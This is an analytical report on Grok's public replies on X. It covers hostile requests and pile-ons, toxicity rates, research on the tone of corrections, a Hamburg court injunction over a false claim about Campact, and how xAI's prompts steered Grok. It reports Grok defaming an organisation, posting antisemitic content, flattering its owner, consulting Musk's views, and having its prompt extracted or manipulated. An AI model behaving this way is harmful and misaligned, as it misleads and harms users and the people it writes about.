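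X could test the whole sequence by randomly delaying some of Grok's verdicts and comparing what happened to the authors, but it does not appear to have published such an experiment.

### Requests as weapons

Some people tag Grok to mock the author of a post. A mocking "is this true?" looks the same as a sincere one, so Nadia would have trouble objecting to it or reporting it.

Other people ask the assistant to rebuke someone, and in Mei and colleagues' study Grok typically did. The person asking can then leave the harsh words to the assistant, much as a prominent user can leave the abuse to their followers.

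Repeated requests can wear an author down even when everyone means well. Suppose forty people ask Grok about Nadia's post, each unaware of the others. If Grok answers 62 percent of them, as it did in Mei and colleagues' study, her thread gains forty questions and about 25 verdicts. Wack and Warren found that posts Grok judged false attracted more requests than posts it judged true, so this is most likely to happen to the people Grok contradicts.

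One person can also ask repeatedly. In Bobek and colleagues' data, only 1.46 percent of users tagged Grok five or more times, but the busiest 1 percent of users accounted for 8.56 percent of all activity. The team sampled Grok's replies, so it will have missed many repeat requests.

In some of the most harmful requests, users ask the assistant to make an image rather than judge a claim. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines synthetic intimate images on X, made without the consent of the people they show. It notes that researchers still lack a systematic understanding of the harms Grok's presence in public threads could cause.

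#### How many requests are hostile?

The two main estimates, 24.4 percent and 0.4 percent, differ so much because Wack and Warren measured whether requests were sincere, while Bobek and colleagues looked for openly abusive language.

| | Wack and Warren | Bobek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 24.4% | 0.4% |
| What it includes | Mockery, jokes, rhetorical challenges and anything that isn't a request for verification | Prompts whose main intent is harassment, defined as hostile, abusive or threatening language |
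| Requests studied | Replies with phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this" | Prompts of every kind that Grok answered |
| Example it would probably miss | "@grok explain why she's lying", which has none of the phrases | A mocking "is this true?", which would count as verification or humour |

A prompt can be insincere without being hostile, as with a friendly joke. Abusive questions can also be sincere, and because Bobek and colleagues' model gave each prompt only one label, it may have classed some abuse as verification or debate. The team also had to leave out exchanges whose prompt or reply was no longer available, and hostile posts are probably more likely than others to disappear.

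The 24.4 percent figure depends heavily on which requests one includes. Wack and Warren's final sample left out requests about deleted posts and about posts that were replies. Of the 36,675 that remained, Claude classed 31,696 as sincere, so only 13.6 percent were not. For the overall figure to reach 24.4 percent, about 60 percent of the excluded requests must have been insincere or unclassifiable. Claude may have had trouble judging questions about posts it couldn't see, or people may be more sarcastic when they are arguing in the replies. Wack and Warren also mention that Renault's team excluded only about 5 percent of answers as humorous.

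Even if only 0.4 percent of prompts are hostile, they can add up to a lot of abuse. If that share had held while Grok was posting 204,000 English replies a day, about 800 replies a day would have answered a hostile prompt. But neither study tracked the people whose posts were questioned, so neither shows how many requests contributed to a pile-on.

### How often is Grok itself abusive?

Migliarini and colleagues ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxic language. It flagged 366 replies, or about 0.09 percent. Of these, it flagged 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It flagged none as threats or attacks on people's identity.

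Three annotators then read all 366 replies to see what had led to them. Grok was rarely abusive unprompted. Users had often asked it to play a character or write in a rude style. One user, for example, asked it to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of a rapper, with swear words added. In other cases Grok copied the hostile tone of the person talking to it.

Both patterns could affect a correction. Colin could ask Grok to explain the roof repairs in the style of an angry drill sergeant, or swear in his question and get a reply in the same tone. The facts might still be right. One flagged reply gave the dates on which the US Defense Department had removed and restored a web page, but began by insulting the person it was addressing.

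The 0.09 percent includes some replies that hurt nobody, since swearing isn't always aimed at a person. It also misses abuse that X or xAI removed before the team collected its data, so Migliarini and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. Their data cover July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages, yet Detoxify recorded no identity attacks. Deletion may be one reason, and the team also sampled about half as many conversations in July as in most other months.

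Polite contempt is harder to detect. Suppose Grok had told Nadia's neighbours, "The council announced the repairs a month ago, for anyone who cared to look." A toxicity classifier would probably pass this sentence because it contains no insult or swear word, but people in the thread would understand that Grok was calling Nadia careless. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that standard classifiers struggle with sarcasm and provocation, which depend on context.

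A classifier that scores one reply at a time also can't measure a pile-on, because it would give the fortieth mildly condescending reply to Nadia the same score as the first. The low rate is good evidence that Grok seldom used openly abusive language in the replies that survived, but weak evidence of how often authors felt belittled.

### Does tagging Grok prevent personal attacks?

The strongest evidence that Grok might calm a dispute comes from Caramancion, who compared 50 corrections written by users with 50 that involved Grok. The corrections responded to false claims about elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrants and crime, and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack on the user who made them, while none of the Grok corrections had. On each topic, between six and nine of every ten human corrections drew attacks.

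A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, although zero attacks in 50 cases doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each correction independently had a probability *p* of drawing an attack, the probability of seeing none in 50 would be (1 − *p*)^50. This falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The true rate of attacks on Grok corrections could therefore be as high as about 6 percent (one-sided 95 percent bound), which is still far below the 72 percent for human corrections.

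The way Caramancion chose the corrections is a bigger problem. The Grok group could include people who had only asked whether a claim was true. Asking that doesn't accuse anyone, so it would probably attract fewer insults than saying the claim was false, even if Grok didn't exist.

The study also included only corrections that had at least one reply. For a request to Grok, Grok's own answer was apparently enough. A correction written without Grok would usually need a reply from another person, who might be hostile. The two groups may therefore have differed in whether anyone was there to attack the corrector. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply received no replies, so many of these exchanges probably ended once Grok answered.

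The users also chose whether to involve Grok. Those who wrote their own corrections may have been more combative or joined arguments that were already heated. Caramancion acknowledges that the observational data cannot establish cause and effect.

For Nadia, the most important limitation is that the study counted only attacks on the person making the correction. If forty people had insulted her or attacked Grok after its reply, the study would have recorded no attack as long as they left Colin alone. The result makes it plausible that Colin is safer tagging Grok than contradicting Nadia himself. But if tagging feels safer, more people may do it, and people who post could be challenged more often, even if those who tag Grok receive fewer insults.

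### Who answers for a false accusation?

An assistant's mistaken correction can turn a crowd against someone who was right, and people are more likely to feel humiliated by treatment they consider unjust. The assistant can also make a false claim about a person or organisation, and one such case has reached a German court.

On August 6, 2025, Grok answered a user on X with a list, in German, of institutions that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaigning association, which Grok said got a large share of its money from the federal government. Grok cited the news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. heise online's *LG Hamburg* adds that the association did not have the tax privileges that German law gives some non-profits.

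Campact asked the Regional Court of Hamburg for an injunction against xAI. On September 23, the court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing to show that the claim was true. Under the rules that applied, the court therefore treated it as false without examining Campact's accounts.

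The judges rejected the idea that a statement is less harmful because an AI wrote it. They reasoned that X users would give Grok's statements particular weight, since Grok describes them as based on facts. They held xAI responsible as the account's operator because it had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there.

The court's reasoning could matter to other people whom Grok falsely accuses, but the order is a preliminary injunction that one regional court issued without an oral hearing, and it does not award damages. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court accepted the case because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, not because people in Germany can generally use X.

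The court treated the case as urgent, but the post was still online when it ruled, 48 days after Grok published it. A pile-on would have done most of its damage by then. A private person might also find it harder than a campaigning organisation to bring a case.

An AI assistant can be wrong about a post without making a false statement about its author. If Grok wrongly wrote "the library will reopen", its claim would be about the library, even if neighbours concluded that Nadia was a liar. "Nadia invented the closure" would be a factual claim about her, which is closer to the kind of statement the Hamburg court prohibited.

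## Does the wording of a correction matter?

Grok could tell Nadia's neighbours about the roof repairs by writing "No, it reopens in six weeks", "You're right that it closes on Friday, but the council says it reopens after six weeks", or "Try reading the council's website before starting a panic." All three would leave readers with the right idea about the library. A gentle reply might persuade people a blunt one would annoy, but it might sound too unsure to change anyone's mind.

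In experiments so far, the tone of a correction has had little measurable effect on what people believe. It has had more effect on how readers see the people in a thread and, in some cases, on whether authors delete their posts.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The most informative recent evidence comes from private conversations. The 2024 study of AI dialogues with conspiracy believers did not show which features made the dialogues work. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by changing one feature at a time. Its first experiment followed the 2024 procedure with 1,290 US adults and GPT-4, again measuring belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

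| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had instructions to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

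Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. Across the conversations, larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or empathy.

The other versions may still have differed from the standard one by a few points. Each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The debate version changed what participants expected, not how politely the AI wrote, and no version was rude. The experiment therefore shows that an AI doesn't need a friendly setting to persuade people, but it didn't test whether insulting them would make the AI less persuasive.

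The second experiment is more relevant to public replies, which are usually a single message. Among 903 people, a full conversation with GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points, one tailored message reduced it by 11.8, and a conversation about something unrelated reduced it by 1.4. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. But the participants had first explained their reasons to the AI, which Nadia had no chance to do.

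### Insults, sympathy and hedging

Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) tested tone directly in *Do the right thing*. In September 2018, they showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a meme that said pasteurising milk destroys its nutrients. One group saw the meme alone. The other groups also saw two users correct it, with links to US health agencies.

The neutral correction began "This isn't true." The affirming one began "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true." The uncivil one told the poster not to be "stupid" and mentioned "idiots like you". Each version gave the same facts. Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales, with higher numbers meaning more mistaken or less civil.

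| | No correction | Neutral | Affirming | Uncivil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about raw milk's nutrients | 4.22 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| False belief about raw milk's safety | 3.02 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.74 |
| Incivility of the correction | – | 2.81 | 2.57 | 4.08 |
| Incivility of the original post | 3.05 | 3.23 | 3.21 | 3.55 |

All three corrections reduced the false belief about nutrients by about one point, with no statistically significant differences between them. But readers who saw the insults rated the original post less civil than people who saw the same post without a correction. If Grok insulted Nadia, her neighbours might think that she was the one being rude.

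With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two tones only if it was at least about a third of a standard deviation. If belief ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, that would be about half a point, nearly half the benefit of the correction. The topic was also not very political, and Bode and colleagues suggest that rudeness could do more harm on subjects people feel strongly about.

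Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, put participants in the position of the person being corrected rather than a bystander. They showed 2,228 Americans up to 28 true and false headlines and asked which ones they would share on social media. As soon as a participant chose a false headline, which 1,589 did, the researchers asked them to imagine receiving a public reply.

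Some people received a direct reply beginning "No way do I believe this article", and others received a hedged one beginning "I'm not sure about this article". The next sentence said either that Snopes rated the headline false or that it came from a website that deliberately makes up stories.

Participants found the hedged replies more polite and less aggressive. But hedging did not make them detectably more likely to answer, or detectably change how accurate they thought the headline was. Raters also scored the participants' written answers from 1 to 7 for how far they accepted the correction. Answers to hedged replies scored about 0.12 points higher than answers to direct ones, with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 0.24 (*p* = 0.051). This estimate is twice the coefficient of 0.06 because the standard errors imply that the statistical model coded direct replies as −1 and hedged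 ones as +1.

Any benefit of hedging was therefore small, but the estimate favours the more polite reply. Martel and colleagues caution that many of their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of style. They tested only one way of hedging, and their participants knew that the person correcting them was fictional. An experiment like this can't show whether a blunt reply would make Nadia defensive in front of her neighbours.

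### Why rebuking abuse is different

Field experiments on replies to racist language have found effects for some senders and some appeals but not for others. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 white men who had directed a racial slur at another Twitter user. He replied to some of them from an account he controlled, reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language. The message was always the same, but the account appeared to belong to a white or a black man and had either a few followers or more than 500.

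Only the white account with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur. The men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week and 0.11 fewer times a day over the first month. After two months, the effect was no longer detectable. Among the 84 men who showed their name or face on their profile, a rebuke from the black account with few followers made them use the slur more.

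Each group had only about 50 men, and Munger compared each with the control group. Finding one clear effect and three unclear ones is weaker evidence of a difference between senders than a direct comparison would be.

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) kept the sender constant and varied the appeal in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*. They took 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages and randomly assigned each to a control group or to one of three kinds of public reply. They told one group that such language hurts the people it describes, told another that their friends and family could see the post, and sent the third a humorous picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

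The appeal to empathy made users 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the post, though this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested (*p* = 0.053). It also seemed to reduce their xenophobic posts by an average of 1.3 over the next four weeks, but this could be chance. The humorous replies and the warnings had no consistent effect.

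A larger follow-up supports the result on deletion, but the effect was smaller. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, replied to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Users deleted 5.1 percent of the tweets that received no reply, 6.6 percent of those that received plain disapproval and 8.7 percent of those that received an appeal to see things from a minority's perspective. The appeals had a clear effect compared with no reply, but none of the three types of appeal did significantly better than disapproval.

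Bystanders also gave fewer likes to tweets that received these appeals, 0.91 on average compared with 1.98 in the control group. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but if they were typical, the extra deletions would have lowered the average only to about 1.90. The difference in likes was not significant after adjustment for multiple outcomes (*p* = 0.08), so it needs further testing.

Of the 418 replies from people who had posted xenophobic messages, Gennaro and colleagues classed 13 as apologetic and 180 as repeating the message or attacking the account that had responded to them. They found no evidence that any strategy provoked more attacks than the others.

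Most people rebuked in these experiments already know that their behaviour, such as directing a slur at a stranger, is offensive. If a rebuke changes what they do, it is probably by making them think about the person they hurt or their own reputation, so it matters who objects and what they appeal to. Nadia, by contrast, lacked a fact, which she and her neighbours can check in the council's notice whatever they think of Colin or Grok.

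The two tasks overlap when an author decides what to do with a mistaken post, because deleting or correcting it is conduct. A considerate reply might make Nadia more willing to do either, even if it didn't change what she believed about the library. The experiments on racist language make this plausible, but their appeals concerned harm to minorities, so they don't show that empathy would help with an ordinary mistake.

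Who sends a correction can also affect whether it persuades people about facts. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people in the stronger of two treatments rated the AI they talked to as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. If Grok's tone suggested that it favored one side, it might lose readers on the other side because it seemed biased rather than because it was rude.

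#### When an AI writes the rebuke

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how bystanders respond when a chatbot, Civilbot, objects to hate speech. Civilbot wrote eight kinds of reply. Each was a question or a statement, had a positive or negative tone, and appealed to reason or emotion. For each of eight topics, participants read a hateful post and a different kind of reply from Civilbot, and answered questions before and after.

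Appeals to reason generally worked better than appeals to emotion, especially when the tone was positive. Participants mostly found the bot credible but its arguments shallow. When it argued badly, it discouraged some from taking part and made others want to step in.

All the participants already opposed hate speech, so Wang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about people who agreed with the hateful posts. But the results are consistent with those from the research on conspiracy beliefs. In both cases, the reasons given mattered most, and a pleasant tone did not appear to weaken their effect.

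### Sources, uncertainty and explanations

Both experiments on the tone of factual corrections included a link in every correction, so neither can show what naming a source adds. The no-evidence version of the conspiracy dialogue cited fewer credible sources, but it also contained fewer facts, so it can't isolate the effect of sources either. The choice of sources may matter. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people's answers shifted more when an AI's message cited sources with different political leanings than when its sources all leaned the same way. The researchers compared the messages afterwards, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

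Naming a source also lets readers check the verdict, a benefit that experiments on persuasion don't usually measure. Nadia's neighbours know where to look if the correction includes "according to the town council", but most of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample gave no such guidance.

Expressing uncertainty probably weakens a correction. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed, confident answers from an AI changed beliefs, although overconfident wording made people less likely to switch sides. Participants felt less influenced by low-confidence answers, and were more likely to move away from the position the AI supported after reading them. Similarly, DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them.

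The hedged replies in the 2021 experiment did not have this problem, probably because they still gave a verdict. "I'm not sure" came just before a sentence saying that Snopes had found the headline false or that its source invented stories. A reply can therefore sound tentative without leaving readers in doubt. When the evidence is uncertain, hiding the uncertainty would be inaccurate. But the council's notice is clear, so telling Nadia that the library "might" reopen would make the reply less accurate.

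Some researchers recommend a short denial, while others recommend a detailed account of what is wrong. Martel and colleagues detected no overall difference between the two, but their "detailed" reply added only a general remark about the website, and participants did not find it more informative. The conspiracy experiment is better evidence for explaining, since belief fell only about a third as much when the AI gave no evidence or reasoning. But the experiment removed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from giving people a true account to replace the false one.

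An explanation can also correct a second mistake. In the milk experiment, the meme did not mention safety, but one of the corrections added that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria. People who saw that correction were less likely to believe that raw milk was safe. Nadia's post said that the library was closing without warning. If Grok mentioned that the council had announced the repairs a month earlier, it would also correct the claim that there was no warning.

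### Confirming what is right

Fact-checkers usually publish denials. Wack and Warren cite research in which only 11 percent of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29 percent of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true. They also cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. A reply that only denies things leaves readers to guess which parts of a post they can rely on.

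Aruguete, Batista and colleagues (2024), in *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, compared confirmations and denials with the same meaning. They surveyed 9,512 adults in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia. Some saw a post saying it was true that a COVID-19 vaccine was effective against the Omicron variant, while others saw one saying it was false that the vaccine was not effective.

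In Argentina, 37.1 percent of people who saw the confirmation said they would like, share or comment on it, compared with 18.9 percent of those who saw the denial. In the other countries, the difference was 13 to 15 percentage points. Most of the increase was in likes, and sharing rose significantly only in Argentina. The confirmation also reduced the share of people who reported anger by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country, which might help in a thread where people are already annoyed.

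The denial contained a double negative, which may have discouraged people from engaging with it. Aruguete and colleagues found no sign that the denial was harder to read, and people spent about the same time on both versions. In three of the countries, they also tested a simpler pair of posts, which put "True:" or "False:" before the statement that dogs don't really understand what we say to them. The confirmation got 8 to 9 points more engagement, and the difference was significant in Chile and Colombia. They report that Spanish speakers took both posts to mean that dogs don't understand us. Any participants who took "False:" to mean that dogs do understand us were reacting to a different claim.

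The study measured engagement and emotions, not belief, so it doesn't show that confirmations persuade more people. It also didn't test posts that were partly right, like Nadia's. Beginning with "Yes, it closes on Friday" might please her and make her neighbours less angry, but someone who read only the first few words would still think she was right about everything. Users in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* misjudged whether the AI agreed with them in nearly 10 percent of trials, so the risk is real. Grok could avoid this risk by putting both facts in the first sentence: "The library closes on Friday for six weeks of roof repairs and then reopens."

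### Jokes, length and insults

The evidence on humour comes mostly from replies to hate speech. The replies with animal pictures in Hangartner and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect, but they told people to stop tweeting without giving reasons. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions that began during the 2015 migrant crisis or in the following years. Hate and toxicity were lowest after replies that stated a plain opinion without insults. Sarcasm sometimes improved discussions too, especially when organised extremist groups were involved.

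That study was observational, so people may have chosen sarcasm in threads that would have improved anyway. Sarcasm aimed at an organised hate group is also very different from sarcasm aimed at someone who misread a sign. These results don't give a feed assistant a reason to joke about Nadia's mistake.

Longer replies persuade better only if they contain more useful information. In the conspiracy experiment, telling the AI to be brief cut its side of the conversation from an average of 1,226 words to 588, and belief fell slightly more than with the standard version, although the difference could be chance. The short version contained 17.7 factual claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 in the standard one, or about 3.0 claims per 100 words instead of 2.1. This fits the finding that detailed answers changed beliefs more, because the AI cut a much larger share of its words than of its facts.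 Even the short version was much longer than a typical reply from Grok, so the result doesn't show how much an assistant can fit into two sentences.

A reply can also address either the claim or the person who made it. The closest test is again the milk experiment, where the uncivil replies called the poster stupid and corrected the belief about as well as the others. Those replies differed from the neutral ones in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing "you are wrong" instead of "this is wrong". But it shows that attacking the poster does not detectably improve a correction and can make the poster look worse to everyone else.

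### Does a courteous style cost any persuasion?

There is no good evidence that wording matters. Readers of the milk corrections were about as likely to accept the facts from a neutral reply as from an insulting one. People accepted polite, hedged corrections at least as much as blunt ones. The AI told to inform rather than persuade was about as effective as the standard one.

The affirming reply about milk reduced false belief by 0.20 points less than the neutral one. That difference could easily be chance, but courtesy might also make a correction slightly less effective. An assistant can avoid this risk by leaving out the sympathetic opening, since participants rated the neutral reply about as civil. On this evidence, a courteous correction needs only to give a clear verdict and the relevant facts without insults.

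If an assistant makes its verdict vague to be kind, it will probably persuade fewer people, and some readers may conclude the opposite of what it meant.

The evidence doesn't show that courtesy makes corrections more persuasive. There are better reasons to be courteous: insults make the person writing them look worse, and considerate appeals may make some people more willing to delete a harmful post. These findings come from simulated feeds, private chats and replies to racism. An experiment that randomly varied the tone of a feed assistant's factual replies to real authors would be a much better guide to how Nadia would react.

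## How does the platform's owner shape the assistant's verdicts and tone?

xAI controls much of what shapes Grok's replies, whereas Nadia and Colin choose their own words. xAI can also change those replies without anyone else's agreement, while a Community Note needs the approval of raters who usually disagree with each other. Grok's verdicts are also far more common than notes. On the questioned posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, Grok answered 30,390 requests and X displayed notes on 968 posts, or about 31 answers for every post with a note.

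### What can the owner change?

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change, since an employee only needs to edit a few lines of text. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". If xAI told Grok to be funnier, Nadia might get the same facts about the roof with a joke about people who can't read signs.

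The owner can also decide where the assistant searches and which sources it trusts, either in the prompt or in the search software. If Grok skipped local government websites, it would miss the council's notice and might tell Colin that the library was closing for good. An owner can even supply its own sources. xAI's model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that launched in October 2025. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026).

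Switching to another model takes more work, because the company has to build and test the new one, and the switch can change the assistant's answers in ways that no one wrote into its instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. In conversations about abortion, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question and to the first message pressing it for one. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. When asked about gun control afterwards, Grok was the only system in the study whose answers mirrored what the user had said about abortion. An assistant that does this in a thread could give Colin a different verdict depending on his politics.

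A platform's owner can also shape the assistant through training, which is more expensive than changing its prompt. Developers choose the texts a model learns from and the people who rate its answers, and the effects persist regardless of the prompt. In June 2025, Elon Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. It is unclear how many of the replies, if any, xAI used.

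Switching the assistant off takes almost no work but costs the owner the whole service while it lasts.

| Means | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whatever the owner publishes or users get the assistant to reveal, with no way to confirm that it is the version in use |
| Search sources | Any links in the reply and, in some products, the search terms, but not the pages that the software left out |
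| Choice of model | The names of released models, but not always which one writes the public replies |
| Training data and raters | Little beyond the company's announcements |
| Switching off | That the replies have stopped, but not why |

### The Grok incidents of 2025

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. It revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed the instruction on a recent recruit from OpenAI. He said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the line once users pointed it out.

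At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for Grok's reply account on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply did not mention baseball. Czopek notes that there is no evidence of a state-sponsored genocide there. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours, that someone deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

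xAI then said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, promised that xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. The company also promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

#### "Politically incorrect"

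Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added to Grok's published prompts, instructing it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. Users were already complaining of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

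xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, and switched off the reply account. But when the company explained the episode on July 12, it blamed different instructions. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had added a set of old instructions to the account's prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. At the 13,000 replies an hour that Mei and colleagues measured later that year, 16 hours is long enough for about 208,000 replies.

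xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread. The second line would be risky even in an ordinary dispute. If the neighbours in Nadia's thread were already angry, Grok would have an instruction to match them.

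The developer Simon Willison, who writes a weblog about language models, first suspected that the published lines were to blame. He later pointed out that the sentence about offending people didn't appear in the prompts xAI had published. People who checked GitHub that week would therefore have seen some of Grok's instructions but not the ones xAI blamed. Willison also relayed an objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, that a small change of prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, xAI's training choices made it possible for the prompt to set off the behaviour.

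#### Musk as a source, and as a subject

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. Within a day or so, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. In Willison's example, it searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)".

An owner's views can enter an assistant's verdict just because the model can identify its owner. On July 15, xAI said that nobody had explicitly asked Grok to look up its owner's views. When a user wrote "What do you think?", Grok's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's product it could find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company added an instruction that responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

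In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists Grok's claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and cleverer than Einstein. xAI deleted many of the posts. On November 20, Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning users had worded their questions to produce such answers.

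That probably explains some of the sillier comparisons, but not all of them. MobileSyrup (2025) points out that one user had only asked for the greatest person in modern history, without mentioning Musk. Engadget notes that the flattery began around the time of an update to Grok 4.1, a few days earlier. xAI did not say what had caused it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was the new model, a new prompt or something else.

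### What are Grok's instructions now?

The public doesn't know how the owner shapes Grok's verdicts and tone. In September 2026, xAI (now called SpaceXAI on its GitHub page) still had prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the reply account on that page. It had last updated them on November 18, 2025, two days before Musk's post about adversarial prompting, though it had updated the code for X's feed algorithm as recently as September 10, 2026.

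If xAI changed the prompt to stop the flattery, it did not publish the change there. It has since released newer models, including Grok 4.3, and would normally adjust the instructions for a new model. The reply account may still be using the 2025 text, but nobody outside the company can check.

An older published prompt for the Grok 4 chat assistant shows some of what such instructions contain. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests a way of auditing models for ideological bias, reproduces the prompt and uses it as a neutral baseline. The prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. That would help Nadia if Colin asked Grok to explain why she was lying. The prompt also listed tools for analysing X users' profiles and posts, which Grok could use to learn the requester's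 politics. When a prompt is published, auditors can test the effect of a line by running the same questions with and without it.

### The *New York Times* test

The *New York Times* did something similar in an analysis published in September 2025. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method.

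By July 11, the answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). That leaves at most about six answers unchanged.

Grok's shift to the right was uneven. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that its answers jumped to the left after the first update following the antisemitic posts, and that xAI reversed this within days. On July 11, xAI used a new prompt to tell Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources like the mainstream media. Four days later, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims.

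Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025).

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | No answer without "neutral statistics" (May 16 prompt) | The left is associated with more violent incidents (July 6 prompt) |
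| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinite (July 8) | Two, scientifically (July 11) |

The question about violence shows how a prompt can bias a factual verdict. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". The later answer was about the number of incidents instead of deaths. An assistant can reverse its verdict by changing what it counts, and a bystander who reads only one of the two replies won't notice.

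The *Times* also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version without these instructions that xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that xAI's instructions, and not only its models, caused much of the slant in the public version.

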